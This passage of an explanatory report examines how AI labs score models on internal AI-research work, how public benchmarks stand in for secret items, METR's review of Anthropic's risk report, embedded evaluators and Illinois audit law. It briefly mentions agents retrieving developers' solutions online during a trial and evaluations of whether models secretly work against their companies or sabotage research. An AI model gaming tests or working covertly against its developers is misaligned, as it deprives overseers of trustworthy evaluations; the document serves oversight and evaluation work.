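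Open-source tasks only partly represent a lab's distributed work. InfraDev uses at most eight GPUs. SWE-Serve uses only one, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out coordination across GPUs and machines. Pass rates on the six SWE-Serve tasks that test overlapping operations were 29 points lower than on its other GPU tasks. If agents have the same weakness on larger systems, a lab's distributed work will be harder for them than these public scores suggest.

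Some lab work has no good public counterpart:

- **Private tooling.** A model may have trained on Megatron-LM's code, and it can find the documentation online. If it hasn't trained on the lab's code, it has to learn the lab's job scheduler and experiment tracker during the test.
- **Very large runs.** Some faults appear only on thousands of GPUs, and few outsiders could afford to reproduce them.
- **Undocumented decisions.** Open-source developers settle many questions in public discussions. The rule that a lab's learning rate scales in proportion to the data may exist only in a chat thread or in somebody's memory.

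These gaps would tend to make public scores too high, but the choice of items can make them too low. InfraDev's minimum of 1,000 lines would exclude the learning-rate fix and probably most of a lab's everyday changes. A lab's ordinary work could therefore be easier than InfraDev but harder than a public set of small changes.

The answers to public tasks are also online. When Williams and colleagues gave three models web access in a trial, all three retrieved the developers' solutions, so the researchers blocked access for the real test.

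### Changes from strangers

Public projects accept work from strangers. In *Your First Pull Request Used to Be a Coin Flip*, dparkmit (2026) used Claude to collect about 143,000 pull requests that outsiders had opened on eighteen AI projects. The projects had merged about 84,000 of them, or 59%. Among newcomers' first pull requests that had received a decision, 52.5% succeeded, with rates ranging from 25.6% to 74.5% across projects.

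In 2026, the success rate for first attempts fell below 50% in almost all the projects, and in one it fell to 4%. The number of submissions doesn't seem to explain the drop, because vLLM and SGLang received the most outside pull requests and their rates fell the least. dparkmit found no explanation that fitted all the projects. This is one person's analysis, and it separates insiders from outsiders only approximately. It also leaves out insiders' own pull requests, so it doesn't measure how much of the merged code outsiders wrote.

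Only about one in six outside contributors who had a change merged ever had a second one merged. A maintainer who accepts a stranger's code therefore usually has to look after it without the author's help, which is a good reason to reject working code or ask for a tidier version. METR's 18 tasks came from two public projects that are unusually strict in this way. An engineer at a lab, by contrast, will still be there to repair her code later, so her colleagues can merge a rough fix that saves a training run. An agent that fails a public project's review might therefore still be useful to a lab.

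The projects in the table may be more like labs than this comparison suggests, because companies pay many of their regular developers. Those developers probably write most of the large changes that InfraDev uses. Evaluators who want a closer match to lab work could use only items whose authors had permission to merge code, since they have long-term responsibility for the project. This would also exclude one-off fixes by outside contributors, though it might leave too few small fixes.

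### Testing the stand-in itself

To test whether public items can stand in for its own, a lab would run the same models on both sets, with the same agent program, budget and number of attempts. It would then check whether the models rank in the same order and get similar scores on both.

SWE-Bench Pro allows a comparison between public and private tasks, although its private code came from startups instead of a lab. Five older models attempted both sets, and eight of the ten possible pairs of models rank in the same order on both. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 swap places, as do Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. *Kendall's tau*, a common measure of agreement, is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total. Here it is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The swaps depend on about six private tasks in one case and three in the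 other, so chance may explain them.

Two sets of tasks can easily rank models in the same order when the models differ greatly in strength. GPT-4o came last on both sets, as it would on almost any programming test. A useful validation therefore needs several models of similar strength and an ordinary coding benchmark as a control. A stand-in built from AI infrastructure is worth the extra effort only if it predicts the lab's scores better than that benchmark does.

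The levels don't have to match, as long as the gap is predictable. Fitting a straight line to the five models' scores gives

private score ≈ 0.64 × public score + 0.5 points

This line is within 3 points of the actual private score for all five models used to fit it, but it is only useful if it also works for other models. Claude Opus 4.6 later scored only 4.8 points lower on the private set than on the public one. If its public score was about 50%, as in another team's test on cleaned containers, the line predicts a private score of about 32%, which is 13 points below the actual score of about 45%. Different limits on the newer runs may explain some of this error, but a lab would still have to repeat the validation with each generation of models.

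Developers can also weaken the link between the two scores by using the public set to improve their agents. Deng, Ruan and colleagues wrote advice based on their analysis of failures, without including any answers. With this advice, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10 of the 19 Megatron-LM tasks, up from 8. The two extra tasks may be luck, and the advice may help just as much elsewhere. But if it suits Megatron-LM better than it suits the lab's own code, the public score will rise faster than the agent's usefulness at the lab.

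It is unclear whether any lab has published a validation of this kind. OpenAI and Anthropic have described tests built from their staff's past work, but those descriptions don't pair the items with a matching public set. OpenAI already has scores from its retired pull-request test, so it could start by running the same models on InfraDev and SWE-Serve. Publishing the paired scores would reveal nothing about the internal items. InfraDev takes several hundred GPU-hours per model, which is little compute for a lab.

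## How can outsiders check a score on secret items?

If a lab compared its own items with a public stand-in, readers would still have to take the internal score on trust, because only the lab's staff can see the tickets, merged changes and grading behind it. The lab has to decide how much of this material it can show outsiders, who have to judge how far to believe the score.

### Why the items stay secret

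To publish the learning-rate ticket as a test item, a lab would have to release the thread, the fix and a snapshot of the surrounding code. Some of the information this reveals would stay sensitive much longer than the rest.

| Reason for secrecy | What the learning-rate item would reveal | Does the reason fade? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | How the lab sets learning rates, and the size of its runs | Mostly, as other labs publish or rediscover the method |
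| Security | The code and addresses of the job scheduler | Partly, once the lab replaces the system |
| Staff privacy | Who wrote what in the thread, including the wrong guess about the warm-up | Hardly, but the lab can remove names |
| Spoiling the test | The fix, which the next model could train on | Completely, once the lab retires the test |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says it does not publish everything about its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

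OpenAI has retired its pull-request test and OpenAI-Proof Q&A, so releasing their items can no longer spoil either test. The other objections to releasing items still apply, but only to some of them. A few of the 20 problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A may well reveal how OpenAI trains its current models, but it is hard to believe that all 20 do.

### What a reader needs to know

A reader can judge a score fairly well without seeing any items if the lab supplies six facts. The table shows how fully the published descriptions of four tests cover these facts.

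| | OpenAI's pull-request test | OpenAI-Proof Q&A | OpenAI's debugging test | Anthropic's next-step test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | Not given | 20 | 41 | 129 |
| Selection rule | Work from internal pull requests | Problems that held up a major project for at least a day | Real bugs that took hours or days to fix | Moments when a researcher took a detour |
| Prompts | General description | General description | General description | General description |
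| Grader error | Not given | Some problems unsolvable, number not given | Not given | Partly, from a check on 127 other moments |
| Human baseline | Not given | More than a day per problem | Hours or days per bug | The researcher's own choice |
| Training exposure | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The entries for selection describe the chosen items more than they give rules that would let someone else make the same selection. A reader can't tell from "real bugs that took hours or days" why OpenAI picked these 41 out of what must be hundreds.

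Most of the gaps have little to do with secrecy. A competitor learns nothing useful from the number of tasks in the pull-request test, or from how often two engineers disagree about whether a patch is correct.

The selection rule matters a lot for CoBench, a newer Anthropic test that thezvi (2026) describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog commentary on the company's August 2026 report. CoBench measures the share of already solved internal problems whose root cause a model can find, excluding those that Claude Mythos Preview solves reliably. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully substitute for its research staff.

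A reader who doesn't know the rule might conclude that Mythos Preview can diagnose about 55% of Anthropic's past problems. But if, for example, Anthropic had started with 200 problems and removed 100 that the model solved reliably, the model's success rate on all 200 would be about 77%. The filter also makes the 85% bar harder to reach than it sounds, since a model could diagnose well over 85% of the original problems and still fall short on the remaining ones.

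### Publishing part of the evidence

A lab can publish statistics about its items, such as how long each took, how many files it involved and how the agent did on each type of work. It can share the most sensitive figures with a smaller audience. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share some measurements of AI R&D automation only with auditors or key government officials, and that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing industry-wide figures. Such figures would protect individual companies only if enough took part. If two labs reported an average success rate of 50%, the lab that scored 70% would know its rival scored 30%. An average can also hide a single lab that is close to full automation, the one the public most needs to know about.

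Publishing a few items drawn at random would show readers what the work is like, but it would be weak evidence of the items' quality. If 20% of a lab's 120 items were faulty, five random ones would all be sound about a third of the time. If the lab chose the five itself, they would nearly always be sound.

Delayed release is more useful. A lab could promise to publish each item two years after it retires the test, except those that an outside reviewer agrees are still sensitive. Outsiders could then find the kinds of faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where it could examine every problem and test. The corrections would come late, but evaluators who know that strangers will inspect their items have a reason to check them first.

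When a lab leaves something out of a report, it should say so, and someone independent should say whether the omission matters. Several footnotes in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report say only that the company removed something to protect intellectual property, so a reader can't tell whether the missing text would change the argument. METR gives a better notice at the start of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions. When METR (2026) announced the report, it explained that the companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. Webull reports that Anthropic's policy now requires the company to disclose any redactions in its public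 risk reports.

### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

METR has also directly reviewed a lab's claim about automated research. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, because the model could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

The company's tests gave little support to that argument. Opus 4.6 had nearly reached the maximum on most tasks in one internal suite of research problems. Another suite included scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, and the model scored 0.613. The conclusion therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level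 researcher within three months, even with better tools and surrounding software.

In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR had seen much more than the public:

- an internal review of Anthropic's report
- some results of the company's monitoring for signs that its research was speeding up
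- the survey questions and details of how Anthropic had followed up with participants
- material from an earlier METR review of Opus 4.6, on sabotage risk, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of that report and answers to more than two dozen questions

Anthropic also sent METR examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 had made and further analysis of how staff used it. METR counted these as meaningful evidence of lower risk. METR doesn't list the items in the two research suites among its materials, though it notes that Anthropic had shared some non-public evidence in other collaborations. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to keep the rest of the evidence out of the public report.

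The survey questions were the most revealing material. The lowest answer a participant could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would therefore have looked the same whether every participant put the chance at 1% or at 45%, which is not a very low risk. Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a threshold in its safety policy. The key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording could push answers downward.

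Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR pointed out that people may feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation, and that following up only with these five could bias the result. It saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had received only summaries of the exchanges. One of the five never answered the question directly, so in the original version of its review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

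METR objected to the argument as well as the survey. It said Anthropic should explain why AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons research. Its objection about acceleration before full automation was based on a case in which AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction.

METR agreed with the conclusion because its own tests had measured what Opus 4.6 could do, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a risky field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence. Outsiders can't get this kind of evidence about a model that only the lab uses, because they can't test it or see what it does.

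Anthropic also had a nondisclosure agreement with METR and could remove sensitive information from the review or veto its publication, but it did neither. METR discussed its drafts with Anthropic and dropped two objections from the updated review because it expected corrections to the risk report. One correction concerned the missing answer, and the other would say that the survey had assumed only "modest" improvements to the surrounding software.

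Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a point-by-point reply. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, it had responded to reviews of an earlier report by saying that it largely agreed with them but didn't endorse every concern. The August report then used CoBench, which at least provides a score and a threshold. But thezvi notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, could have requested an outside review of that report and did not.

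### Reasons to report high or low

Neither Anthropic nor METR suggests that anyone designed the survey to mislead. But its flaws all pushed the estimate down, which suited Anthropic because a higher estimate would have triggered stricter safeguards. OpenAI has the same incentive under its own thresholds.

Other audiences, such as investors, customers and the engineers a lab hopes to recruit, reward a high figure because they want to hear that AI is already doing much of the lab's work. A lab can satisfy both kinds of audience without stating anything false by choosing a different measure for each. Anthropic's February survey reported productivity gains between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, and the company noted that these results were more modest than those from its earlier surveys of its heaviest users. A lab could cite the heaviest users' results in an announcement and the wider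 group's in a safety report.

Readers should look for errors that would help the lab, which depend on how the lab uses the score. If the score is meant to show that a model is below a safety threshold, they should ask whether the agent had a generous budget and good tools, and whether the items were unusually hard. If the score appears in a product announcement, they should ask whether the items were easy or whether the model had seen them before.

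The threshold matters as much as the score. Opus 4.6 exceeded the 0.6 threshold, and Anthropic then relied on other evidence. That was legitimate, because exceeding a threshold meant to rule out a capability doesn't prove that the model can do the job. But if labs respond to every exceeded threshold with another argument, the thresholds don't constrain them. thezvi expects labs to change a threshold, or find a way around it, when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. A lab could reduce this suspicion by stating beforehand what it will do if a model exceeds the threshold.

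### Checking a score step by step

METR's review tested an argument. To test a score on secret items, an outsider needs some control over which items count and who grades them. Suppose a lab has merged 1,000 changes in three months and wants to report how many of them its agent could have done. The lab and an outside checker could proceed like this:

1. The lab lists all 1,000 changes, writes down the agent's budget and the rule for success, and commits to these documents.
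2. The checker tests whether the list is complete.
3. The checker draws 120 items at random.
4. The lab runs the agent on every drawn item and keeps the full records, including failures and items that would not run.
5. The checker draws 60 of the solutions at random and has engineers grade them again without seeing the first verdicts.
6. The lab runs the same agent, with the same settings, on a public benchmark.

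The commitment in step 1 uses a *hash*, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. The lab publishes the hash before the agent starts. If it later swaps an item or relaxes the rule for success, the new documents won't match the published hash. The lab should add random characters to the file and keep them secret, because otherwise a rival could guess its contents and check each guess against the hash. It can also hash each item separately, so that it can later reveal one and prove it was on the list without showing the others.

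Without a commitment, a lab can raise or lower its score by choosing which genuine results to report. If the agent's true success rate is 50% and the lab draws ten different sets of 120 items, the best score will average about 57% and the worst about 43%. A commitment doesn't stop a lab from trying out easy and hard items in private before it writes the list, so the checker has to control the draw as well. The checker can take the random numbers from a source that neither side controls, such as a public lottery held after the lab has published the hash.

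A random draw from an incomplete list is still biased. To test the list, the checker could pick 50 changes from another record, such as the log of automated tests run on every proposed change, and see whether they appear on it. If the lab had left out a tenth of its changes, all 50 would appear only about one time in 200. If it had left out 2%, all 50 would appear about a third of the time, so this check reliably catches only large omissions. It also misses work that never led to a merge. Finding that work would require a list of tickets or projects.

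Regrading shows how far to trust the verdicts. Suppose the engineers find 6 errors among the 60 solutions. The best estimate of the error rate is 10%, but the true rate could be from roughly 4% to 20%. There would be only about a 3% chance of finding six or more errors if the true rate were 4%, or of finding six or fewer if it were 20%. Halving that range would take about 240 regraded solutions.

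Grading errors can make the reported score too high or too low. Say the lab reported 84 successes out of 120, or 70%. An error rate of 4% to 20% means between 5 and 24 wrong verdicts. If all of them were bad solutions that passed, the true score would be between 50% and 66%. If all were good solutions that failed, it would be between 74% and 90%. If the two kinds were equally common, the score would still be 70%. The checker therefore has to report the two kinds of error separately.

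The engineers who regrade need to understand the lab's code, and few outsiders do. The lab's own staff could regrade if the checker hides from them which solutions had passed. The checker can also mix in test patches, for example 20 known to be good and 20 with a deliberate fault, and count how many the graders judge correctly. This will reveal any grader who passes the overwrite patch for the learning-rate ticket.

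The public benchmark in step 6 tests the lab's setup. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 75% on SWE-Serve. If OpenAI ran that model with the settings of its internal test and got 90%, readers would know that the settings were unusually generous or the agent had found the answers online. A result of 50% would suggest that the agent had too small a budget or poor instructions. Readers should look for this problem when a low score supports a safety claim. The checker should see the records of both runs, because a lab could otherwise use good settings for the public test and weak ones for the secret test.

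None of these steps shows whether the model trained on the items. To settle that, the checker would have to see the lab's training records or draw only items from work finished after training ended.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Someone has to be able to carry out such checks. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The two companies have since taken different approaches.

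Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since their partnership of December 2025. Evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

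On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for risk assessments, though companies have given it access to models and tokens to run them.

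The terms on publication are much better than those of the May review. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators. The lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. The middle tier sees more and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator on the top tier. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require cuts in a few categories fixed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified, without revealing what they covered.

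METR cannot access customers' data, legally privileged communications or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears architecture leaks because the evaluators may also work with other companies, but will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. METR must also keep the work of its six staff separate from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

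Excluding architecture would limit a check on work items, because the hidden items are likely to be among those closest to the next model. If six of the 60 solutions in the regrading sample involve architecture, and METR finds five errors in the other 54, the sample contains between 5 and 11 errors, depending on how many of the six are wrong. That is an error rate of 8% to 18%, before allowing for sampling error.

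Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they will spend most of their time keeping up with documents (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). He is probably right about the whole lab, but the team could easily check one score if METR chooses to do it. Regrading 60 solutions at an hour each would take one person about a week and a half.

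OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, gives the fullest account. METR will look for behaviour that goes against OpenAI's intentions in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against the company. Transluce will review the tests of alignment, and Goodfire will study the models' internal workings during training. None of the agreements covers the models' scores on OpenAI staff's past work, so nobody outside the company is yet due to check them.

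According to thezvi, the agreements also give less access than Altman promised, because they are short pilots that exclude the company's internal chat and limit whom the evaluators can talk to. These limits would matter a lot for checking a work item, since much of the information about it is in chat and in people's heads. If an OpenAI engineer told an Apollo evaluator that a test problem was unsolvable, Apollo couldn't publish that unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be cut, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

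Engineers who know that a score is misleading may also hesitate to say so. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC article, reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but whoever is right, the firings give other engineers a reason to keep quiet.

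### What audit laws would reach

These arrangements are voluntary, and so is the accord on external auditors that the largest American AI companies signed at the White House in September. But Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American state law to require independent audits of AI developers. The requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

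The annual audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the auditor must examine the developer's compliance with the Act and its internal controls, and must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The company can't make the auditor's pay depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it became law, adds that the auditor must get access to the materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

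These rules would solve part of the problem with Accenture and Anthropic, because they address money as well as access. But the audit checks compliance. According to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026), companies must have their safety frameworks audited against their own standards. If a lab promises in its framework to test each new model on past research work before wide internal use, an auditor could find out whether the lab ran the test and followed its own procedure. The law doesn't seem to require anyone to regrade the solutions or check whether the items were representative, and a lab whose framework doesn't include such a test wouldn't have to run one.

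The public would see little of what the auditor found. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that the company must publish only a "high-level summary" of the audit, within 30 days of receiving it. State officials will get more. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says that large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A lab that relied on work items in such an assessment might have to include the result in its summary, but officials reading a score of 59% would face the same questions as any other reader.

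The bill's opponents reasonably worried about who would do the auditing. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes a Republican senator, John Curran, who saw nothing in an early draft to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Legislators then clarified who may audit and what the audit must cover, but a representative of the industry group TechNet still objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements. For scores on past work, the steps above would remove much of the subjectivity because checking a hash requires no judgement, but regrading would still depend on an engineer's opinion.

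Other laws require less checking. New York's RAISE Act had a similar audit clause until legislators removed it during negotiations. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), RAISE and California's SB 53 make developers publish and follow a plan for managing risks from internal use, but set no minimum standard for the plan. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more relevant to work items, because companies that sign it must assess their models' ability to automate AI research and tell the EU's AI Office how they use a model to develop other models. The AI Office could therefore ask a signatory how it arrived at a score on its own past work, though the answer might never become public.
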